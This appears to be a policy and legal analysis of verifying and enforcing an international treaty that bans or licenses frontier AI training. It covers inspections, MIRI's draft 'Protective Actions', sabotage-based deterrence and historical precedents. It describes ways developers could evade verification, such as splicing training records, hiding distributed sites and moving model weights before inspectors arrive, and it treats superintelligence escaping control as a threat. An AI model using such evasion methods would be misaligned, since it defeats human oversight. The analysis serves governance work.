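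Inspectors can check that a training run matches its entry by repeating part of the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes choosing random pairs of consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and rerunning the training between them. If a developer had falsified 5% of these segments, inspectors who reran 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment. The paper also lists ways to cheat, such as joining the records of different runs.

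None of these methods finds a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A developer could also split a training run among several small sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. Limiting the speed of connections between chips would make this harder while still letting existing models answer questions, and MIRI's draft allows the technical body to impose such limits. The *Mechanisms* paper describes them as promising but notes numerous drawbacks, and better methods of distributed training would make the limits less effective.

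### Challenge inspections

Under MIRI's draft, a party that suspects a hidden site may request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting party must accept the inspectors. No party has to receive more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

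The requirement for consensus is a serious weakness, because the council consists of the United States and China, and no inspection can take place unless both approve it. If China suspects a secret American data centre, the United States can block the inspection. A smaller party that suspects its neighbour needs the consent of both powers.

The drafters modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote against them within 12 hours. That rule would suit an AI treaty better, but it doesn't guarantee that states will request inspections, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

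The American and Chinese veto matters less at declared sites, where Article VII provides for continuous checks without a new vote. Both powers also keep their own intelligence services, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Vetoing an inspection would itself increase suspicion, but a suspicious government would then have to either accept the uncertainty or turn to sanctions or stronger measures without the evidence the inspection could have provided.

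Even a prompt inspection might come too late to catch a run in progress. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so an operator could copy it over a network and wipe the machines within 24 hours. Removing 10,000 chips unnoticed would be much harder. The duty to declare chip clusters helps inspectors because an undeclared cluster is a breach even if they can't prove what it was doing.

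Governments may resist inspection for reasons other than cheating. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, describes a trade-off between security and transparency: monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets. To address this, MIRI's draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but military data centres are where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden training run.

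### How the administration can fail

If an approving body deadlocks, it blocks every application, which inconveniences developers but is safe. In MIRI's draft, however, a deadlocked council also can't order a challenge inspection or find that a party has broken the agreement. Drafters could require consensus to approve a training run but let a single member's request trigger a site inspection.

Capture is more dangerous because the body then approves runs it should refuse. Few people understand frontier training well enough to review it. MIRI's draft quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large budget to build a frontier model. Many reviewers would therefore come from the companies they review, or hope to work there later. The American aviation regulator similarly left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees,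 and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Companies would find it harder to capture inspectors from rival states, which is an advantage of MIRI's arrangement, but those states could trade approvals with each other.

A body can also approve applications out of habit, without being corrupt. After fifty applications with no accident, reviewers may read the fifty-first less carefully, even if it involves a new kind of model. A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers have become careless. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,000 applications. Critics called it a rubber stamp, and the court replied that it often required changes before approving an application. A body that reviews AI could record the changes it demanded, and sometimes give reviewers a test application with a hidden fault to see whether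 they find it.

A ban fails most easily when a government passes the law and then does little to enforce it. The government might want the jobs that a data centre brings, or lack the staff to inspect one. Under the standard that ITLOS set for seabed mining, such weak enforcement would breach a duty of due diligence, but the other parties would have to prove it. A lack of prosecutions wouldn't tell them whether there were no violations or no one was looking for them. An approving body at least keeps records of applications, conditions and refusals that others can examine. A treaty with a ban could create a similar record by requiring each party to report how many inspectors it employs, which sites they visited and how many chips they counted, and by letting foreign inspectors repeat some of the visits.

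## Legal grounds for acting against a violator

If a state breaks an AI treaty, the other parties could respond by doing anything from cancelling a ministerial visit to bombing a data centre. International law sets stricter conditions for harsher responses, and a breach alone does not make force lawful, whether the treaty bans further advanced AI or requires approval for it.

The rules come mainly from three texts. The Charter of the United Nations governs the use of force, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how treaties bind states and how they end. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers the consequences of a breach. The Commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on many of them as statements of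 customary law.

Suppose Canada has joined an AI treaty, and a company there trains a model with 5×10²⁴ operations. The treaty either bans such runs or requires an approval that the company never got. Brazil, another party, finds out. Under the Commission's articles, the training counts as Canada's act only if Canada directed or controlled the company, or later adopts the run as its own. Otherwise, Canada is responsible only for failing to prevent the run, and only if the treaty required it to do so.

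| Response | Against a party in breach | Against a non-party | Does the type of clause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts | Always available | Always available | No |
| Suspension of the treaty | After a material breach | Not applicable | A little: a missing approval may be a minor breach |
| Countermeasures | After a breach, within limits | Only if it breaks some other rule | A little: a late approval may end the breach |
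| Security Council measures | If the Council finds a threat to peace | The same | No |
| Force | With Council authorisation, in self-defence or with consent | The same | No |

### Unfriendly acts and sanctions

Brazil can always respond with acts that are unfriendly but break no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. Brazil does not have to prove a breach first, because it could lawfully take these steps even against a country that had done nothing wrong.

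Governments often call such measures sanctions, a word the Commission considers imprecise. Whether a sanction is legal depends on whether the state imposing it has a duty to the target to provide what it withholds. For example, the United States may block sales of AI chips to Canada if no agreement obliges it to allow them. An export ban between members of the World Trade Organization usually breaks trade rules unless an exception applies, such as the one for national security. Drafters could reduce this uncertainty by having the parties promise not to use trade agreements to challenge sanctions for a proven violation.

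Even these measures could hurt an AI programme, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose capacity. But an embargo would do little to stop a training run already under way.

### Suspending the treaty

A party may also suspend the treaty after a material breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Normally a party can suspend a multilateral treaty on its own only if the breach specially affects it. Under disarmament treaties, however, any other party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone after a material breach, because each state limits its weapons on the understanding that the others will too. An AI treaty would very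 probably qualify for this exception.

The legal grounds depend a little on the type of clause. A run far above a ban threshold plainly violates an essential provision, but some breaches of an approval requirement would be failures to file forms for runs that the body would readily have approved. The International Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2010, about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. It found that Uruguay had authorised the mills without the notification and negotiation that a treaty with Argentina required, but rejected the claim that a mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the court held that its finding of a breach was a sufficient remedy. A government that allowed a harmless model without approval could hope for similar leniency.

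Suspension would be an odd response to a dangerous training run, since it would free the other parties to start their own. The Commission recognises that parties to such treaties may prefer continued performance. Under an approval requirement, the approving body has a more useful option, which is to refuse the violator's next application. A ban doesn't provide this option because there are no approvals to withhold. Drafters would have to make past compliance part of the test for approval, or the violator could object that the refusal had nothing to do with safety.

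### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but is lawful because that state broke one first. Brazil might freeze Canadian government assets or suspend an air traffic agreement with Canada. According to the International Law Commission, any party to a disarmament treaty may respond on its own to a breach that radically affects all the parties, even if it has suffered no measurable damage. Brazil would therefore not have to show that the Canadian model had harmed it. After a lesser breach, Brazil could still demand that Canada stop, but its right to take countermeasures would be controversial.

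Before acting, Brazil must call on Canada to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Its purpose must be to induce compliance, not to punish. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted much of the river, and the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

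If Brazil acts on a misreading of the evidence and Canada has broken no rule, Brazil becomes the violator, even if its mistake was sincere. When the evidence leaves a one-in-three chance of innocence, as in the previous section's example of an unmatched run, a cautious government would choose retorsion first.

The two clauses give the violator different ways to end a breach. Under a ban, Canada would have to stop the run and probably delete the model, because the Commission's articles require a violator to restore the earlier situation where possible. Under an approval requirement, Canada could stop the run, apply late and resume lawfully if the approving body agreed. This gives a government a way to back down without losing the project, but a dishonest government could apply just to gain time.

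Under the Commission's articles, Brazil must suspend countermeasures if the violation has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. A late application meets neither condition while the company keeps training, so it would not by itself oblige Brazil to suspend them. The treaty could change this rule, since states may replace the general law on countermeasures with their own procedure. For example, members of the World Trade Organization must get authorisation before they suspend trade obligations in retaliation.

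Countermeasures may never involve force, so the legal status of cyber sabotage depends on its effects. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and many lawyers regard such physical destruction as force. An operation that only corrupted a training run and left a useless model might not count as force. It might then be a lawful countermeasure against Canada, although corruption that Canada could not repair would be hard to call reversible. If Canada were not a party to the treaty and had broken no other obligation, Brazil could not justify the operation as a countermeasure.

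### The Security Council

The Security Council can impose measures that bind nearly every state, including those outside an AI treaty. It first has to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A treaty violation is neither necessary nor sufficient for that finding, so it makes no legal difference whether the violator ignored a ban or an approval requirement. The Council could act against a lawful project if its members agreed that the project endangered peace.

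The United Nations Security Council can order economic measures and, under Article 42 of the UN Charter, authorise military action if it considers other measures inadequate. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to train a superintelligence, can therefore block any resolution against themselves. The Council is more useful against a smaller state that both of them want to stop.

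### Force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The generally accepted legal bases for using force on another state's territory are Security Council authorisation, self-defence and that state's consent, and they do not include a treaty breach.

A state that bombed a data centre could not rely on a plea of necessity in place of self-defence. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows the plea if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, a description that seems to fit superintelligence. But the plea cannot excuse violating a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not agree to set it aside, and lawyers generally count the prohibition of aggression among these rules.

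Self-defence under Article 51 requires an armed attack. Some governments and scholars accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but others reject this. Supporters of a strike on an AI project could argue that a superintelligence might leave no time to respond once it was running, so the last chance for defence is during training. This argument has some force if the danger is as great as they believe.

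It also stretches the meaning of "attack" too far to ignore. A company that trains a model for sale intends no attack, and a system that escapes its developers would not be carrying out their government's orders. Nobody can yet say which training run would produce such a system. If a forecast of catastrophe were enough to justify force, rival states could bomb each other's laboratories whenever their experts disagreed. Existing law would probably not permit a strike on a training run without much better evidence of a coming attack, and violating a ban or training without approval would add little to that evidence.

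### Does a ban give better cover?

A government that wants to act against a violator needs other states to believe its accusation, even where the law does not require their agreement. Advocates of a ban can argue that their clause makes this easier. If no one may train above a threshold, evidence of a larger training run is enough to prove a violation. The accused government cannot claim that an application is pending, that its approval covered a larger model than its rivals think, or that the council refused permission for political reasons.

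An approval requirement, however, can provide stronger grounds than an accusation. If the approving body has examined a project and refused it, Brazil would be enforcing a decision made by several states instead of its own opinion. A government that lets the project proceed anyway cannot easily plead ignorance.

But this advantage exists only if the developer applied. A company that meant to cheat would probably never tell the body about its project, so there would be no refusal to cite. A refusal may also show less than it seems to, because the council may have rejected the application over a missing section on data security or been unable to agree. And a refusal predates the violation, so somebody still has to establish that the company trained the model anyway.

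Parties to a ban can also get a collective finding of a violation if their treaty lets a council or court decide whether a party has broken it. The voting rule then matters more than whether the treaty bans further advanced AI or requires approval for it. On MIRI's two-member council, for example, each government could block a finding against itself. A body that excluded the accused from voting could give the other parties stronger legal grounds for acting under either clause.

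Approval can also protect a project, because a state that considers a training run dangerous will find it harder to justify interfering if an international body has examined and approved it. This protection is desirable if the body is competent, but a serious problem if companies have captured it. A ban avoids the problem except where it allows exemptions.

### States outside the treaty

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty does not create obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. Under the Commission's articles, a state cannot breach an obligation that does not bind it. If Canada had never joined the AI treaty, its company's training run would not violate a ban or an approval requirement, even if the parties objected strongly.

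If nearly all states refrained from such training and regarded this as a legal duty, a customary rule could eventually bind non-parties that had not persistently objected. The customary duty to prevent environmental harm would also bind non-parties if courts extended it to AI. Until then, the parties could rely on retorsion and the Security Council. Pearce warns that even strict enforcement mechanisms could fail without the cooperation of third parties.

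To press states to join its proposed treaty, MIRI would cut off non-parties from chips and chip-making equipment and have members ban imports of non-parties' AI services. Members could use the coalition's computers for beneficial applications, and poorer members would get technical help. Most of these measures need no legal justification beyond compliance with trade agreements. MIRI also proposes sabotaging prohibited research in non-party states and arresting people who move abroad to conduct it. The arrests would raise questions of jurisdiction, especially for a researcher who was never a citizen or resident of a member country. Sabotage would need a legal basis outside the treaty, because the treaty could not create one against a state that had not signed it.

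### MIRI's Article XII

Article XII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to provide legal grounds for acting against a violator. It lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or another actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target does not have to be a party. The actions may include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

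The article treats these actions as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate and may not serve as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Immediately or as soon as security permits, the party must also publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies the targets and commits the party to stop once stated conditions are met. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions or treat them as provocations.

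Article II's presumption about intent makes these powers much broader. In principle, even a hospital that trained an oversized cancer model without a carve-out could face Protective Actions. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should prevent a strike, but the hospital would depend on them for protection.

The drafters concede that a treaty could leave the threat of force implicit, as similar treaties often do. They state the threat openly because they think that deterrence is central to the agreement and that clear rules may prevent misuse. They also expect states to defend themselves regardless of what the text allows. MIRI's summary of the draft presents verification, dispute resolution and orderly withdrawal as alternatives that could prevent conflict.

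Article XI is meant to make those alternatives fast enough to use. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a breach, it may order more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. But Article XII does not require a state to wait for this recommendation before striking.

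The legal objection is that the article relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter to claim that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, without establishing that Article 51 permits such action. A group of states cannot widen the Charter's exception to its ban on force by signing another treaty, because Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over other agreements. Parties can promise not to retaliate or complain, but that does not make a strike on a non-party lawful. The drafters' precedents, which include Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025, show that states use force and sabotage against weapons programmes but do not establish that the law permits it.

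Article XII also lets a single party decide whether the evidence is credible. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards by consensus, so if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country by mistake, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. A target with nuclear weapons might also retaliate, whatever it had promised in the treaty. A defender of Article XII could answer that the same dangers would exist without it, and that it at least obliges the attacker to state a limited aim. That is a good reason to include safeguards, but they don't require letting one state act alone.

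### Consent in advance

A state that signs Article XII may have consented to force on its own territory. Under the Commission's articles, valid consent is a justification, within the limits of what the state agreed to. There is disagreement over whether a state can consent years in advance to force that it later opposes.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, is the leading example. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state decides to. Some lawyers read the article as valid advance consent, while others hold that military intervention against the government's wishes still needs Security Council authorisation.

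The Union came close to testing the article in Burundi. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and threatened to recommend intervention if the government refused to admit it. Burundi refused. A month later the heads of state, who had the right to intervene but lacked the political will to fight a member government, decided not to send the force without Burundi's agreement.

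Article 4(h) requires a collective decision, while MIRI's Article XII lets one party decide. An AI treaty could adopt the African Union's model and allow force only after a vote that excluded both the accuser and the accused. This would still leave doubts about whether the UN Charter permits the force, but it would reduce the risk that a rival would invent a violation. It would also be slow, which could matter if a training run were nearly finished.

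The legal grounds for acting against a state are hardest to establish after it withdraws. Under Article XV of MIRI's draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI infrastructure, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The drafters cite the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, so the case does not show that consent to force survives withdrawal. A government that had left the treaty would probably argue that its consent ended when it withdrew.

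### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, under which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

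Rivals could start with espionage and covert interference in training and, if these failed, move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this threat already exists, because great powers would not calmly let a rival gain permanent superiority. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

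The threat doesn't depend on a ban, an approving body or a signed treaty, so it could restrain states that refuse to negotiate. But it gives nobody a legal right to carry it out. Covert interference would often violate the target's sovereignty, and a physical attack would be subject to the UN Charter's prohibition of force. Article XII requires a public explanation and an end to the action once the danger has passed, whereas the victim of secret sabotage may not know who did it or what would make them stop.

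Deterrence also works only if a rival can notice the project, judge that it is becoming dangerous and damage it before the decisive system exists. Copies of the model in several countries would make this much harder. MIRI warns that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a rogue project.

A treaty could make the threat of sabotage clearer by stating which projects would provoke it. A ban is the simpler trigger, since any training run above the limit is unacceptable. Under an approval requirement, the parties would have to leave approved projects alone, including a rival's. A government that would sabotage an approved project has not really accepted the approving body's judgement, and developers would learn to hide their projects.

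### Osirak, 1981

The closest legal precedent for a strike on a lawful technical project is Israel's destruction of the Osirak nuclear reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence because Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which banned it from acquiring such weapons but allowed reactors under international inspection.

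Twelve days later, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It noted that, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspections in Iraq had been satisfactory, and it called the attack a serious threat to the agency's whole inspection system. The Council also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered Iraq entitled to redress. According to the Council's voting record, all fifteen members voted for the resolution, including the United States, Israel's main ally. The Council imposed no sanctions.

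The case suggests that under an AI treaty, a good inspection record can make a strike much harder to defend. A project approved by an international body would have the same advantage, and probably a larger one, since the body would have decided that it could go ahead. The case does not prove that the inspectors were right to be confident. Iraq later built a secret weapons programme while still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors discovered how much they had missed only after the 1991 Gulf War.

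### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War, the Security Council imposed an unusually strict weapons ban on Iraq. Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors would supervise the destruction of the banned weapons Iraq already had. The Council had earlier authorised member states, in Resolution 678, to use force to expel Iraq from Kuwait and restore peace in the area.

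In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It found Iraq in material breach of its disarmament obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of serious consequences. Even though this finding came from the most powerful body in international law, states disagreed about whether it allowed them to attack Iraq.

Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued in March 2003 that Iraq's material breach of the ceasefire conditions revived the Security Council's 1990 authorization to use force. Ten days earlier he had privately advised that a further resolution would be the safest legal course. France, Russia and China maintained that Resolution 1441 did not automatically permit war, so only the Council could decide on the next step. The United States and Britain invaded without a new resolution, and investigators later found no stockpiles of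 the weapons that the two governments had cited as the main reason for war.

Even the British argument would not help a party to an ordinary AI treaty. That argument was that the breach revived an earlier Security Council authorisation of force, and an ordinary treaty would have no such authorisation to revive. If states wanted a breach of an AI ban to permit force, the Security Council would have to say so expressly, preferably with a rule about who decides whether the violator has missed its last chance.

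### Iran, 2025

Iran's case involved both a ban on weapons and a dispute about permitted technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban uranium enrichment or make it subject to international approval. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran had not complied with its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and other targets the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

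Israel argued that Iran was close to having nuclear weapons and threatened Israel's existence, and that the two countries were already in armed conflict. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Iran called the strikes aggression against facilities under international inspection and claimed a right of self-defence for its own missile attacks. Critics pointed out that, three months earlier, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. That made it hard to argue that an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, as the strikes' defenders would need to do unless a broader armed conflict already justified them.

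The agency's finding did not authorise force, but it gave Israel and the United States a better record to cite than Israel had in 1981. The Security Council had condemned the 1981 attack but did not condemn this one. That may have had more to do with politics than with the finding, because the United States had taken part and could veto any resolution. The strikes also interrupted the inspections. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which could then no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

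In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began a legal procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, let a participant in the deal report serious non-compliance. The UN's earlier sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and because the sanctions would return without a vote, an ally of Iran could not veto them. The sanctions returned in September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid.

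The Council could endorse an AI treaty in the same way, so that sanctions would follow a reported violation unless the members voted to stop them. Neither the United States nor China could then use its veto to protect itself, which is probably the main reason both would resist such a rule.

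## Older treaties that chose between prohibition and approval

Neither clause has been tested in an AI treaty, but states have used both for Antarctic mining, uranium enrichment and deep-seabed mining. Antarctica is the clearest comparison because largely the same governments agreed on an approval requirement for mining there, abandoned it and adopted a ban, all between 1988 and 1991.

### The Antarctic minerals convention of 1988

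Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and most others recognise none of the claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set these disputes aside and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, but it has no rules on mining. The states that make decisions under the treaty, known as Consultative Parties, spent six years negotiating such rules. In June 1988 they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988).

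The convention divided mining into three stages. Prospecting, which covered surveys and drilling up to 25 metres deep, required nine months' notice to a new commission but no approval. Exploration (deep drilling to measure a deposit, for example) and development (the mine itself) were unlawful without a permit.

Before exploring, a state had to ask the commission to open an area, and a single formal objection was enough to block the opening. If the commission opened the area, a committee of ten states, four with territorial claims and six without, decided on each application. Approval needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group, so with everyone voting, at least three claimants and four of the others had to agree.

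Under the earlier voting model, opening an area was much harder than getting a permit. If the commission had twenty members and each accepted a proposal independently with probability 0.9, the chance of no objection would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. On the same assumption, the committee would pass 93% of applications. An applicant would therefore succeed at both stages 11% of the time, and nearly all the failures would result from the need for consensus.

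The test was also strict. No mining could begin until the members had judged, on adequate information, that it would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate. A state could not apply for a permit until it was bound by a separate protocol on liability for damage, which the commission had to adopt by consensus. Anderson, in *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining*, reported that some people considered the environmental standards nearly impossible to meet.

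However, the rules favoured an operator once it had an exploration permit, which gave it exclusive rights to the deposit. The committee then had to issue a development permit without delay, unless changed plans or newly discovered environmental effects called for different terms. An AI treaty with separate permits for training and release would also need to settle how freely the approving body may refuse a release permit after the developer has paid for the training run.

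### Why Australia and France refused it

On 22 May 1989 the Australian government announced that it would not sign the convention. In *Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (Hawke, Evans and Richardson 1989), Prime Minister Bob Hawke and two of his ministers conceded that the convention was "very much better than no protective regime of any kind". But they wanted no mining at all and thought they could persuade other governments to agree. France joined Australia that summer.

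Refusals by Australia and France were enough to stop the convention, because both had claims in Antarctica. The convention needed ratification by 16 Consultative Parties, including every state required to set up a committee for each part of Antarctica. Each area's committee had to include any state with a claim there, so any claimant could keep the convention from entering into force. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists 19 signatories but gives no ratification date for any of them. Two of the signatories, China and Japan, signed after the Australian announcement.

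The switch was partly political. According to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*, France was the first to express doubts, and Australian environmental groups put heavy pressure on Hawke's government. The pressure grew after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in March 1989. Pursuit's *When Australia’s first environment ambassador helped save Antarctica from mining* adds that Hawke saw a chance to win support at home. The treasurer, Paul Keating, also opposed the convention, although his department's recorded objections concerned revenue and subsidies.

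In *Protecting Antarctica*, Evans (1990), Hawke's foreign minister, gave the fullest argument for preferring a ban. He pointed out that most defenders of the convention already accepted that nobody could mine safely for at least several decades, so he saw no reason to keep the option open. He also argued that the convention would bring mining closer, because it allowed prospecting immediately, let companies keep their results secret and promised them secure title to what they found.

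Defenders of the convention replied that states would overturn or ignore a total ban. Evans answered that the Antarctic Treaty's bans on military activity and nuclear explosions had lasted three decades, and asked why an agreement that allowed for mining should be any more stable.

His point about the decades without mining can also be used to defend the convention. If nobody was going to mine before 2020 or so, the convention would have done the environment little harm in the meantime, and its rules would have been ready when prices rose. The argument about incentives is stronger. Companies that had paid for prospecting would have wanted a return, and they would have lobbied the commission to open an area. According to Anderson, environmental groups similarly argued that any procedure for allowing mining, however rigorous, would end in mining. Nobody can check this prediction, because the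 procedure never came into use.

Refusing the convention was also risky. The Consultative Parties had promised not to mine, but only until the "timely entry into force" of the convention. If the convention failed and no ban replaced it, that promise would have had little basis. Hawke and his ministers said they would try to strengthen and prolong the promise, and in this case the parties continued to refrain from mining. A government that rejected an approval requirement for AI in the hope of getting a ban would take a similar risk with much less time, because AI developers are already at work, whereas no mining company was operating in Antarctica.

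Australia also legislated at home before it had an international agreement. In August 1990 Evans announced a law against mining in the Antarctic territory Australia claims and by Australians elsewhere in the region, and he described it as a signal to other countries. By then, he said, many governments were considering a moratorium of 30 years or longer, and the United States had called for an environmental protocol. ControlAI's British bill is also meant as a signal to other countries.

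### The Madrid Protocol of 1991

The Consultative Parties negotiated the Antarctic mining ban in just under a year, over four sessions, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The minerals convention had taken six years and ran to 67 articles. The ban is a single sentence, Article 7 in the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991): "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Negotiators who forbid an activity don't have to settle who votes on it, who pays for the reviews or how to choose between competing applicants. The Parties could also work quickly because hardly anyone wanted to mine in Antarctica.

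The exemption for research caused more difficulty, since geologists use many of the same methods as prospectors. Evans distinguished the two by whether they share their results. The Antarctic Treaty requires scientists to share their findings, whereas prospectors want to keep theirs secret. This test doesn't settle every case. Russian ships have surveyed the seabed off Antarctica for years, and in 2024 British MPs heard evidence that the work might be a search for oil, although Russia had given assurances that it was scientific. An AI treaty could hardly use the same test, because publishing a better training method would spread what the treaty restricts.

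Although one treaty required approval and the other imposed a ban, they place almost the same duty on governments. Under both, each party must make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to see that no one breaks the rules. Both let the parties inspect one another's stations. If a non-party starts mining, the only specified response is for members to draw that state's attention to the activity. The choice between approval and prohibition made little difference to enforcement here. The Madrid Protocol contains nothing like the Protective Actions in MIRI's draft.

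Article 25 sets the conditions for ending the ban. Until 2048, all the Consultative Parties have to agree. From then on, 50 years after the protocol entered into force, any one of them can call a review conference. An amendment at that conference needs a majority of all parties, including at least 20 (three-quarters) of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. It then takes effect only if three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all 26 from 1991. Each of the 26 can therefore still block an amendment after 2048, which is why the Australian Antarctic Program calls the "50-year ban" a misconception.

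Even a unanimous vote would not be enough to end the ban on Antarctic mining. The explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) mention the further condition that a binding legal regime for mining must be in force. Under Article 25 of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, that regime must include an agreed way to determine whether any mining is acceptable and, if so, under which conditions. The ban can therefore end only if something like an approval requirement replaces it.

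The protocol also allows withdrawal, under a provision the United States insisted on in 1991. If a conference adopts an amendment to the ban and it has not entered into force three years later, any party may give notice to withdraw, which takes effect after another two years. Suppose a conference in 2050 agreed to allow regulated mining, and Belgium, one of the 26, refused to ratify. From 2053 the other states could give notice, and from 2055 the protocol would no longer bind those that did, so Belgium could hold determined states to the ban for only five years.

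The ban on mining in Antarctica has held, but this is weak evidence that bans work, because there was so little to gain from breaking it. Evans himself mentioned the cost of mining and the "absence of known resources". The protocol also took more than six years to enter into force, because all 26 states had to ratify it. The delay did no harm in Antarctica, where the voluntary restraint continued, but six years of unrestricted AI development could defeat the purpose of a ban.

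### Uranium enrichment: a promise and a permission

Uranium enrichment is far more valuable and more dangerous than an Antarctic mine. It raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of it, most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, and enriching uranium to 4% takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material. A country that enriches uranium for its reactors is therefore well placed for a breakout, a rapid move from permitted capacity to the forbidden weapon.

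The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves enrichment lawful, so the United States adds its own conditions. Before American companies may export reactors or fuel to a country, its government must sign a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Under the standard terms, the partner needs the American government's approval to enrich uranium that came from the United States or that it used in American equipment.

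The United Arab Emirates accepted a ban instead. In its 2009 agreement, it promised to have no enrichment on its territory and no reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. American officials later called this the "gold standard" and tried to get other countries to accept it. Taiwan did so in its 2014 agreement.

The two clauses differ in what they cover as well as in their defaults. On a literal reading of the standard terms, a country that enriches uranium from Kazakhstan in centrifuges of its own design may not need American consent, because neither the uranium nor the equipment is American. The same plant in the Emirates would break the agreement wherever its uranium and equipment came from. But the Emirati promise applies only within the country's territory, so the government could still buy a share in an enrichment plant abroad.

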